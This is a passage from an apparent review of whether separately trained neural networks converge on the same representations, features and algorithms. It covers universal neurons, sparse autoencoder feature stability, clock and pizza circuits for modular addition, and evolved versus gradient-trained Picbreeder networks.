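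Training improved the match to the brain for every type of image, but the network trained on everyday pictures scored highest, both in early visual areas and in the prefrontal cortex. All three networks had the same objective, so it cannot explain why their scores differ. Cell images contain no dogs, streets or faces, so the improvement from training on them must come from more general regularities in images, or from the objective and architecture.

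Network size had a smaller effect. In a separate comparison of networks trained on 1.7 billion everyday pictures, average correlation with brain scans rose from 0.096 for a network with 21 million parameters to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. A still larger network's score roughly tripled during training, reaching half its final value about 2% of the way through. Its match with early visual areas developed before its match with prefrontal areas.

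Raugel and colleagues measured how similar networks are to brains, not to each other, and two networks can match a brain equally well through different components. They also acknowledge that they tested only one objective. Their results show that data matter when the objective is fixed, but they don't show whether data matter more than the objective.

### When architecture matters

Architecture seems to matter most when networks have had little training or data. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) compared networks with recordings from primate visual cortex. Convolutional networks matched the recordings better than other designs, especially early in training and with small datasets. Convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole image, which suits the structure of pictures, while transformers have to learn more of that structure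 from examples. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, also developed fairly similarly under different training signals.

Flexible comparisons can hide such differences. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, tested nine architectures against scans of the human inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area. All nine predicted the scans well, but only after the researchers had trained the networks and reweighted their components to fit the scans.

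### Signal, bias and noise

Bangachev and colleagues treat convergence as a statistical problem, with a model of what goes into an activation vector:

f(X) = A · (Z(X) ⊙ M) + η

Z(X) is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes an input has. For a photograph of a dog on a beach, the entries for "animal", "fur" and "sand" might be 1 and nearly all the others 0. M sets how strongly the network expresses each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A assigns each attribute a direction in the activation space, and η is the error term.

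Only Z is the same for every network, so the researchers call it the signal. M and A depend on the architecture, objective and data, so they count as bias. The error η is noise, which should shrink as a network trains on more examples. The model predicts that strong networks will place the same inputs close together, because those inputs share many attributes. The networks' overall geometries can still differ because M and A vary between them.

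The researchers tested the noise term with single English words, whose frequency is easy to measure. They compared language models with text-embedding models on successive groups of 500 words, from the most common to the rarest. Agreement on nearest neighbours was higher for common words and fell roughly in line with 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency. Statistical errors usually shrink this way as samples accumulate. By this rule, a word a hundred times rarer has ten times the noise. The trend persisted for words that every model handles as a single token, and for nouns, verbs and adjectives separately.

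This is good evidence that the amount of data affects agreement, because each comparison uses the same two models throughout. It does not show that the signal comes from the world, since common words also appear in more of the passages that two training sets share, and this overlap would also raise agreement.

A test of the bias term subtracted each model's average vector from its representations and rescaled the results. This raised agreement for every pair of models, so some of the apparent disagreement came from a constant offset.

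Bangachev and colleagues compared 30 sets of representations in 435 pairs and used regression to predict each pair's similarity from properties of the models. Similarity was higher when the less-trained model in a pair had seen more text or images, and when the older model had been released more recently. It was also higher between two text models and lower between a text model and an image model. The pairs are not independent, because each set of representations appears in 29 of them. Model size, amount of data and release year also tend to rise together. The regression uses modality to represent the objective, so it cannot separate the effect of predicting words from the effect of reading text.

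### Common data and common habits

Surveys of existing models all face the problem that developers learn from each other and draw on the same sources. Li, Vu and colleagues list GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi as trained on parts of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. GPT, Llama and PaLM also share Wikipedia and collections of books. Two of these models might therefore be alike because they were trained on many of the same pages. An experiment by Li, Vu and colleagues shows that shared training examples can raise similarity.

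Shared training files cannot so easily explain agreement between a language model and a vision model trained without captions. That agreement is weak at fine detail, but it suggests that the two sets of files reflect a common source. That source may be people's choices about what to photograph and write about, which shape what ends up on the web, rather than the world itself. Raugel and colleagues' everyday pictures, for example, came partly from Instagram posts. Networks trained on such material could converge on what people pay attention to, which is only part of reality.

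Distillation, in which a student network is trained to imitate a teacher, links networks more directly. Two students of the same teacher are not independent cases, and neither are a student and its teacher, so counting them separately inflates the evidence for convergence.

Shared design choices also make networks alike, as Huh and colleagues warn. In the regression, newer models resembled each other more. Bangachev and colleagues attribute this to better models being closer to the truth, but it would also happen if developers had come to favour the same recipes. The choice of optimiser alone can produce alignment in the linear networks that Ziyin and Chuang analysed, so shared recipes are a plausible alternative explanation to shared objectives.

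### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What changes | What stays fixed | What the result still mixes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciernik and colleagues, 64 models | objective, data, architecture and size | nothing | objective with data |
| Ciernik and colleagues, eight networks | objects or scenes | objective and the four architectures | subject matter with number of classes |
| Li, Vu and colleagues, labels | overlap in labels | images, loss formula and architecture | overlap with number of classes |
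| Li, Vu and colleagues, examples | share of examples in common | task and architecture | nothing major, but the source never changes |
| Chen and Bonner, architectures | architecture | task and images | architecture with seed |
| Chen and Bonner, tasks | task | architecture | task with seed and image alterations |
| Raugel and colleagues | size, training length or type of image | objective | similarity to brains with similarity between networks |
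| Bangachev and colleagues, words | word frequency | the two models compared | frequency with shared text |

None of these comparisons changes only the objective and also repeats each objective from several seeds, so none measures how much of the similarity between two networks depends on their sharing an objective. The experiments on objectives also use vision networks. Nearly all large language models begin with next-word prediction on overlapping web text, so the effects of their objective and data have hardly been separated. The comparisons also don't separate the effect of a shared world from the effect of shared human choices about what to record. That would require training data that describe the same world but were not selected by people.

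## Do separately trained networks learn the same features?

Most studies of convergence compare the overall geometry of representations, which can match even if no unit in one network has a counterpart in the other. Olah and colleagues claimed that features are universal, so testing their claim means checking whether separately trained networks respond to the same properties of the input.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

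A feature is easiest to compare when a single neuron carries it. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for such neurons under favourable conditions, in GPT-2 models with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. They studied the neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and recorded their activations on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, they took these steps:

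1. Correlate its activations with those of every neuron in a second model, and keep the highest correlation.
2. Randomly mix the second model's neurons within each layer and repeat the search. The result is the correlation to expect if single neurons had no special role.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first, and average the difference over the four other models.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if this excess correlation was above 0.5, though they note that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) were universal, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The matches were not lucky pairings, since a universal neuron's best and worst matches across the other models differed by only about 0.1 on average.

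Universal neurons fire rarely but strongly, and most have a clear trigger. Many respond to one word or word fragment, and 18 of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds to them. Others respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical property such as negation, or a topic such as medicine.

Some of the matching neurons have a recognisable effect on the output. One raises the probability of numbers that look like years, and others lower the probability of a set of tokens. A few change the model's overall confidence. Others can switch off an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, by making it attend only to the start of the text. The five GPT-2 medium models also arranged these roles similarly across layers, even though few of their individual neurons matched. In all five, neurons that promote particular tokens became more common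 after the halfway point, and neurons that suppress them outnumbered them near the end.

A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that universal neurons appear early in training and that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages. Removing them significantly increased the model's loss.

Yamins and Nayebi's theorem guarantees matching units when two networks are exactly linearly related at neighbouring layers and the task needs most of their units. GPT-2 models probably fail at least one of these conditions, and they also use a smooth relative of the ReLU, so the small share of matches does not refute the theorem.

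### Rosetta neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended the search to eight vision models with different architectures and objectives, including classifiers, self-supervised networks, CLIP and three image generators. Two neurons matched if each was among the other's five most correlated neurons. A set of models typically shared around 50 concepts, such as contours, noses and the colour red. A shared objective cannot explain these matches, but shared training data might, because most of the models had trained on ImageNet.

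Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied a similar rule to language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. Each neuron had to be the other's single best match, with no minimum correlation. For pairs of Pythia models that differed only in seed, the counts were:

| Parameters | Neurons | Matched | Share |
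|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

Larger networks shared more neurons, but these made up a smaller share of the total, so by that measure the networks diverged with scale. The same pattern appeared between different model families, where the number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Chance does not explain these matches, since only about 20 to 100 remained when the researchers compared the two models on mismatched inputs.

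Longer training did not steadily increase the matches either. The two 410-million-parameter models had 9,770 matching neurons after 2 billion tokens and 5,178 after 300 billion, although their loss presumably fell throughout.

Changing the model family had a small effect. Two Pythia-160M models trained from different seeds shared 3,156 neurons, and Pythia-160M shared 2,672 with a GPT-2 model of similar size. GPT-2 has different training data and a somewhat different design, but the same next-word objective. This gives some support to the strong claim, although it covers only about 7% of the neurons. Those neurons are important, since setting them to zero damaged Pythia's predictions far more than zeroing the same number of other neurons in the same layers.

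### Why the shared fraction shrinks

Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern by competition for neurons. A network has more features to represent than neurons, so most neurons carry a mixture of several. Suppose the feature of rank r has importance proportional to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. Let sᵣ be the strength of that feature in its best neuron, divided by the strength of everything else in that neuron. The network then maximises

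Σ r^(−β) · log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature further brings less and less benefit. The solution is

sᵣ = (r₀ / r)^β − 1 for r below r₀, and 0 beyond it

The cutoff r₀ and the number of features isolated well enough to match between networks both grow as N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. With β = 1.5, ten times as many neurons would give about 4.6 times as many matches. As the network grows, the important features get cleaner neurons, while the rest stay mixed together in ways that differ from run to run.

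Two measurements fit this account. Matched neurons became more selective with scale, while unmatched neurons did not. In larger language models, matched neurons also responded more often to specialised text such as code and mathematics.

But the model assumes that both networks have the same features and differ only in how they mix them, so it can't show that the unmatched neurons contain shared features. To find out whether they do, researchers have to separate the mixtures.

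### Extracting features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Bangachev and colleagues used to compare vision models, is a small network that rewrites an activation vector x in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec f + c

Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction in the activation space. The full set of features, called a dictionary, usually has many more entries than x has dimensions. In the common TopK version, the autoencoder keeps only the k largest entries of f for each input.

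Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They paired the features one to one to maximize total similarity. A feature counted as shared if its encoder weights and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

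Paulo and Belrose compared two feature dictionaries for the same network and found that only 30% of the features were shared for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, and 42% for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000. Because each comparison involved a single network, the differences come from the method used to identify features and are not evidence that separately trained language models learn different ones. By the same test, two identical copies of Llama 3 8B would appear to have 70% of their features unique to each copy.

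The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per input, and rose with longer training. An older type of autoencoder, which penalises the total size of the feature activations instead of fixing the number of active features, gave more repeatable dictionaries. Many of the unshared features had clear explanations, so each autoencoder probably misses some interpretable features that another would find.

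### Unstable features in reproducible subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders had learned a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of features were stable (found in at least 95% of the autoencoders), and about 10% were unstable (found in at most 5%).

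The unstable features contributed little. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words. To allow for this difference in frequency, the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-word predictions. But the damage was averaged over ordinary text, so a feature that matters greatly in a rare situation would barely affect the result.

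The unstable features together also occupied a lower-dimensional part of the activation space than the stable features did, and this subspace was much the same in every dictionary, so they were less arbitrary than they looked. Suppose two autoencoders each cover the same plane with two perpendicular directions, but one pair is rotated by 45 degrees relative to the other. Each direction then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with its closest counterpart. Every feature has a match at a threshold of 0.7 and none does at 0.75, although both pairs describe the same plane.

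Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They placed 20 known features in a two-dimensional subspace and 80 others in general positions. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but a feature from the crowded subspace reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding can make features unstable, but not that it causes every unstable feature in GPT-2.

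A feature is idiosyncratic if it appears in one network but not in another trained with the same objective and data. An unmatched feature is good evidence of a difference between the networks only if it recurs across several autoencoders trained on its own network and lies outside the subspaces that autoencoders find in the other. A count of idiosyncratic features should also take into account how much each one contributes, as with Chen and Bonner's components.

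A plausible explanation of what a feature responds to does not show that the feature is stable. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no features were stable, but automatic methods could still find high-scoring explanations for the features.

### Transformers and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, built a correction for the instrument into their comparison. They compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a 130-million-parameter version of Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text from token to token. Both had trained on the same text. For each Pythia feature, the researchers found the highest correlation with any feature in the other set, and repeated the search in two easier cases:

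| What differed | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| the autoencoder's seed only | 0.81 |
| the language model's seed as well | 0.76 |
| the architecture as well | 0.74 |

The cross-architecture score falls 0.26 short of a perfect match, and 0.19 of that shortfall appears even with a single network. Changing the language model's seed adds 0.05, and changing the architecture adds only a further 0.02. The effect of architecture may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and so offered twice as many candidate features. Matching features tended to be at the same relative depth in the two models. Unlike the features, individual neurons in the two models showed almost no similarity.

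The average combines simple features, which matched closely, with complex features, which matched less well. Over 30% of Pythia's features had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95. These mostly responded to single tokens, such as a particular suffix or punctuation mark. More complex features typically scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Two such features may respond to the same theme but favour different examples of it. Complexity had a weaker effect on the scores when both autoencoders described the same network, which suggests that the networks do differ in their complex features and that the autoencoders explain only part of the lower scores.

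### Relations between features

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) asked whether matching features are also arranged in the same way. They paired features from different language models by correlation. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or blank space, pairs with no top token in common, and pairs that shared a feature with another pair. Typically about 20% of pairs remained.

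Researchers compared the directions of paired features in middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B using a form of canonical correlation. The score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. RSA, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195. The directions were therefore close to linearly related, but the relative distances between features differed across the two models. The researchers had also discarded 80% of the pairs with a filter that favoured pairs that already agreed, so the score of 0.70 describes a selected minority. The 80% figure does not estimate the share of features unique to one model, because it includes every pair dropped for responding to punctuation.

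### Autoencoders trained on several models at once

Another approach is to train autoencoders on several models together, so that they learn a common dictionary. A crosscoder, for example, gives each model its own encoder and adds the encoders' outputs into one shared list of features. Dhimoila and colleagues tested what such methods establish. They separated two properties:

- Translation means that the features extracted from one model are enough to reconstruct the other model's activations.
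- Concept consistency means that each feature stands for the same thing in both models.

Neither property reliably produced the other. A dictionary has more features than the activations have dimensions, so different combinations of features can reconstruct the same vector. A crosscoder's separate encoders generally could not translate on their own and did not produce consistent features. Its shared list of features is therefore partly a result of its design and does not by itself show that the models already had the same features.

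Dhimoila and colleagues trained separate autoencoders explicitly for both properties. Matching only the overall distributions of the models' features failed to match individual inputs, but supplying the correct pairings for 1% of the data was enough to fix this. In artificial data with known shared and private factors, training for translation recovered the shared factors without erasing the private ones. Joint training can therefore find common features without forcing all features to be common, at least in that simple setting.

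### How the count depends on the matching rule

| Comparison | Rule for a match | Share that match |
|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues: neurons, Pythia-160M seeds | excess correlation above 0.5 | 1.26% |
| Dravid and colleagues: neurons, Pythia-160M seeds | each is the other's best match | 8.6% |
| Wang and colleagues: features, Pythia and Mamba | best correlation above 0.95 | over 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose: features, one Pythia-160M | one-to-one partner, cosine of at least 0.7 in both sets of weights | 42% |
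| Gerasimov and colleagues: features, one GPT-2 | any decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 | about 75% |

For neurons, changing the matching rule alters the result about sevenfold within one model size. Dravid and colleagues' theory may explain why no threshold stands out. If a feature has isolation s in both networks, the two neurons that carry it have a correlation of s / (1 + s). The number of features that pass a correlation threshold c is then proportional to (1 − c)^(1/β), which falls smoothly as c rises. With β = 1.5, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removes about two-thirds of the matches.

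The threshold of 0.7 is less arbitrary for features, because Paulo and Belrose found that similarities fell into a high group and a low group on either side of it. However, their 42% and Gerasimov and colleagues' 75% each describe a single network. The two figures differ because of the rule, the dictionary size, the model and the layer.

Agreement between language models on individual neurons is limited to a small but important minority. Agreement on features is much wider, and most of the apparent disagreement comes from the autoencoders. Simple, frequent features recur across seeds and even across architectures, so the objective and the data together may well account for them. The case is weaker for complex features, which match only loosely. In Wang and colleagues' results, the extra disagreement between seeds is 0.05 in average correlation. This doesn't show how many features are unique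 to one model, because a small average drop could come from slight differences in many features or from the complete absence of a few.

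## Do networks trained on the same task compute the answer in the same way?

Two networks can respond to the same features and still combine them differently. To compare whole algorithms, researchers need a task small enough that they can work out every step a trained network takes. They usually choose modular addition, in which a network receives two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and must output the remainder after dividing their sum by p. With p = 12, this is clock arithmetic, so 7 + 8 = 15 gives 3. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol with its own learned vector, called its embedding, so nothing in the input indicates that 7 comes before 8.

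### Numbers on circles

After training, the embeddings often lie on circles:

number t → (cos θt, sin θt), where θ = 360° × k / p

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. With p = 12 and k = 1, consecutive numbers are 30° apart, as on a clock face. With k = 5 they are 150° apart, so the numbers occupy the same twelve positions in a different order. A network usually has several circles, in different directions of its activation space.

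*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found this circular pattern in networks trained on modular addition. The pattern contradicts the theory of neural collapse, which predicts that a classifier will spread its p classes evenly over p − 1 dimensions, with every class equally far from every other. The loss formula treats all wrong answers alike, so the circle must come from something else, most plausibly the structure of addition in the training data.

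### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and reported two ways of adding on a circle. Nanda and co-authors had already described the first, the clock. The second, the pizza, was new. Both can add 7 and 8 on a twelve-hour dial:

| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Place the numbers | 7 at 210°, 8 at 240° | 7 at 210°, 8 at 240° |
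| Combine them | add the angles: 450°, the same as 90° | average the two vectors: direction 225°, length 0.966 |
| Read off the answer | 90° is the position of 3 | double 225° to get 450°, or 90°, the position of 3 |

The average of two vectors points halfway between them, so doubling its angle gives the sum of their angles. If the two angles are more than half a turn apart, the average points in the opposite direction from half their sum, but doubling turns that 180° error into a full turn, which makes no difference.

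A network has only coordinates to work with, and in coordinates the two methods need different operations. The clock relies on identities such as

cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

which multiply one input by the other. Attention can do this, because it multiplies activations by weights that themselves depend on the input. The pizza's averaging step needs no multiplication, and for the doubling step a network can use the approximation

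cos 2t ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|

ReLU units compute absolute values easily, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). At t = 225° both absolute values are 0.707, so the difference is 0, which is the cosine of 90°. A similar expression gives the sine.

The two methods also give different scores to a candidate answer c:

clock: cos(θ(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| · cos(θ(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the length of the average vector.

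### Why one circle is not enough

The pizza algorithm fails when its inputs are opposite each other on the circle. On the twelve-hour dial, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8. The correct sums are 8 and 10, but both pairs give the same point, which has no direction to double. The extra factor is zero there, so every candidate answer scores zero. The clock algorithm has no such factor, so it adds 1 and 7 as well as it adds 7 and 8.

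A second circle helps only partly here. At frequency 2, both 1 and 7 sit at 60°, so their average has full length and doubling its angle gives 120°. But 2 and 8 both sit at 120° on that circle, so the answer could be either. Adding more circles does not let a pure pizza solve this on any dial with an even number of positions, because inputs half a dial apart average to zero at every odd frequency, and even frequencies give the same score to answers half a dial apart.

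With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite on the circle, and a second circle at a different frequency can handle pairs that are nearly opposite. Two numbers that differ by 29 are 177° apart at frequency 1, so their average has a length of only 0.03. At frequency 2 they are 6° apart, and their average has a length of 0.999.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by deleting all but a few circles from a trained pizza network. With one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the inputs. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a clock network with three circles got 100%. For each isolated circle of the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

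The clock also benefits from several frequencies, but for a different reason. With 59 numbers and frequency 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.994, so a little noise could reverse their order. Adding the scores from other frequencies widens the gap, because they add up at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

### What moved networks from one to the other

All these networks had the same objective and the same kind of data. Zhong and colleagues varied the attention rate to see what determined the algorithm. This setting blends learned attention with a constant pattern that treats both numbers alike, from fully constant at 0 to normal attention at 1. Networks learned the pizza algorithm at low rates and the clock algorithm at high rates, with a fairly sharp transition between them. The transition came at a higher rate in wider networks. The researchers suggest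 that width makes the linear layers more capable but adds less to attention, whose weights remain single numbers. As a further test, they trained very wide networks with normal attention and obtained a pizza after several tries, which suggests that the seed matters as well.

A smaller change, to how simple networks without attention combined the two embeddings, also had a large effect. Networks that placed the embeddings side by side in one longer vector behaved very differently from those that added them together, and less often had circular embeddings.

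Many networks did not fit either description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy had circular embeddings by the researchers' strict criterion, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left open how those networks add. The circle is therefore less universal than the list of studies in *Beyond Neural Collapse* suggests. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), however, found the pizza algorithm again in its own networks.

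If this account is right, the strong claim fails at the level of algorithms, because changing the architecture changed the method even though the objective stayed the same. The weak claim is compatible with this because it assumes a fixed training recipe.

### From clocks to other groups

In mathematics, a group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, subject to a few conditions. Numbers under modular addition form a group, and so do the 120 ways of shuffling five objects, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other.

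Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks solve all such tasks by one method. Mathematicians can assign each element a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For modular addition, these matrices are rotations. A group has several of these assignments, called irreducible representations in a sense unrelated to a network's activations. The proposed method has three steps:

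1. Turn the inputs a and b into their matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab), the matrix of the correct answer.
3. For each candidate c, multiply by the matrix that undoes c and add up the diagonal entries. The total is largest when c is the correct answer.

For rotations, that total is 2 cos(θ(a + b − c)), twice the clock's score. Choosing an assignment then amounts to choosing a frequency.

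Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups, using two architectures and four seeds for each, and reported that the method fitted all of them. In one network trained on shuffles, two assignments explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and deleting the remainder did not increase the loss. But across 50 seeds on the shuffling task, networks differed in which assignments they used, how many they used and the order in which they learned them. Most used two assignments, and none used the largest one. Transformers consistently used fewer assignments than simpler networks, despite having more parameters. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for the weak form of universality and against the strong form.

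A symmetry explains part of this variation for modular addition. If p is prime, multiplying every number by the same non-zero constant leaves the addition table valid but turns one frequency into another. An objective computed over the whole table therefore cannot favour frequency 3 over frequency 17. The selection must depend on the random starting weights and the choice of training examples, much as the order of units in a layer depends on chance. The assignments for shuffles differ in size, so this symmetry cannot explain why the selection varied there.

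### The case for one abstract algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one procedure. They base it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a sum into smaller ones. To add 7 and 8 modulo 12, one can work modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately:

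- Modulo 3 the answer is 0, so it must be 0, 3, 6 or 9.
- Modulo 4 the answer is 3, so it must be 3, 7 or 11.
- Only 3 is in both sets.

Each of these sets is a coset, a group of numbers that leave the same remainder. A unit whose activation rises and falls as a wave can pick one out. With p = 12, a wave of frequency 4 peaks at exactly 0, 3, 6 and 9. A prime such as 59 has no useful cosets, but a wave still has high values on numbers that lie close together on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency gives an imprecise set of candidates, and the network adds up the evidence from several frequencies.

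This needs surprisingly few frequencies. If a network picks m of them at random, then with probability at least ρ every wrong answer scores at least δm below the right one, provided that

m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five frequencies are enough for p = 59 and seven for p = 590. In trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of p.

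The researchers also found that, in the first layer of all the architectures, the input to most units closely fitted the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b with the same frequency. Replacing units with their fitted waves generally left accuracy at 100%. Relabelling the numbers so that every frequency became 1 made units from clocks and pizzas look alike. With p = 66, which does have useful cosets, networks tended to learn the frequencies that pick out those cosets exactly.

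A network with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings is an exception, because it learns about p/2 frequencies instead of a small number. Adding either trainable embeddings or another layer reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

They also argue that the account extends to shuffles. According to their review of earlier work, Stander and co-authors examined networks trained on shuffles under the conditions Chughtai and colleagues used, and concluded that the networks used cosets instead of multiplying matrices. Two careful analyses of the same kind of network therefore reached different conclusions about its algorithm. Both the matrix method and the clock formula can explain most of the variation in a network's scores, but that is not enough to identify how the network computes them.

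### Does the clock occur at all?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that supposed clocks are nearly the same as pizzas in their actual geometry. They start from the two-wave description of a first-layer unit. If both waves have the same phase φ, the unit's input is

cos(θa + φ) + cos(θb + φ) = 2 cos(θ(a − b)/2) · cos(θ(a + b)/2 + φ)

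The first cosine is the pizza's extra factor. Across all units with one frequency, the inputs then form a flat disc, the set of averages the pizza uses. If the two phases are unrelated, the inputs form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface in four dimensions that records each number's position separately. Neither case produces the circle that the clock requires.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on a clock network and a pizza network downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' collection. For one frequency in each network, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation, and the representations formed a disc in both. In networks that placed the embeddings side by side, they formed a torus. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice."

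That conclusion may be too strong. The newer study examined the first layer before its ReLU, whereas Zhong and colleagues relied heavily on the final scores. On a scale where 0 means the right answer's score depends entirely on the distance between the inputs, Zhong's pizza network scored 0.17 and their clock network 0.85. Two networks can apparently start from similar discs and still end with quite different patterns of scores. The small difference between the newer study's two attention designs was also statistically significant.

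### A dispute partly about grain

McCracken and colleagues compare their abstract algorithm to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, which one programmer might write with a linked list and another with a queue. They accept that clock and pizza circuits could differ greatly in detail. To that extent they and Zhong and colleagues are describing the same networks at different grains:

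| Description | What the studies found |
|---|---|
| Combine imprecise evidence from several frequencies | fits the clocks, pizzas and simpler networks that McCracken and colleagues tested |
| Geometry of the first layer | a disc in three architectures, a torus when embeddings sit side by side |
| Operation that combines the inputs | disputed: multiplication in some networks, or absolute values in all |
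| Number of frequencies | depends on p, the depth and the type of embedding |
| Particular frequencies | vary between seeds |

The third row is a factual dispute, because a network either multiplies its inputs or does not. How finely we compare networks matters most in the second row. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count discs and tori as one class, because a linear map flattens a torus into a disc. But flattening loses information. For a twelve-hour dial, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are different points on the torus but are both at the centre of the disc. A nearest-neighbour score or CKA would detect that difference.

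The first row is the most general and the least informative about any one network. Once units follow waves of several frequencies, almost any successful way of combining them will fit the template. The template's recurrence is informative mainly because it shows that very different architectures learn waves at all. Someone who knew the task could perhaps have predicted that, but not what the lower rows describe.

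### The same picture from differently organised networks

Researchers disagree about whether networks trained on modular addition learn different algorithms. The internal difference is easy to see in another small setting, where networks take a pixel's position and output its colour. Running one of these networks over every position produces an image, and researchers can plot each unit's activations as an image in the same way.

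*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines three networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm mutated and recombined the networks that produced the chosen pictures, adding units over time. The three networks produced pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. The researchers converted each one into an ordinary layered network that did exactly the same computation. They then trained a second network with the same layered architecture to copy the picture, starting from random weights and using gradient descent.

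The copies' images looked essentially identical to the originals, but their internal units showed different patterns. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and separate units corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the copy, units showed irregular patchworks, and the two halves of the image matched only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the first a unified factored representation. They call the second a fractured entangled representation, because it splits one regularity into several pieces and mixes unrelated regularities together.

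They also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved networks, changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth, close one eye or swing the apple's stem, while the rest of the picture mostly stayed intact. In the copies, changes usually distorted the whole picture and broke its symmetry. The researchers chose the published examples to show both kinds of network at their best, but they also released the full set.

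The contrast could have been an artefact of looking at single units, since a network's features may be well organised without lining up with its units. Kumar and colleagues therefore redrew the copy's activations along their principal components, but the results looked only slightly more orderly. They also changed weights along random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes, and the difference remained. Copies that used only ReLU units were fractured too.

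### What the comparison leaves open

Unlike the copies, the evolved networks were not trained to minimise an error in pixel colours, because the target picture did not exist until visitors had bred it. The comparison shows that networks with equal outputs, and so equal loss, can be organised very differently, as the exact solutions for linear networks also show. It does not show that two runs of the same training would differ. Gradient descent might produce similar internal structure from every seed, and Kumar and colleagues did not report similarity scores between copies.

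The search method was one of several differences. Evolution began with small networks and enlarged them, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull did. People also chose which pictures survived, and they tend to like symmetry. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which the same evolutionary algorithm, matching a fixed picture without human guidance, produced much larger networks than the originals. They take this as a hint that pursuing a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

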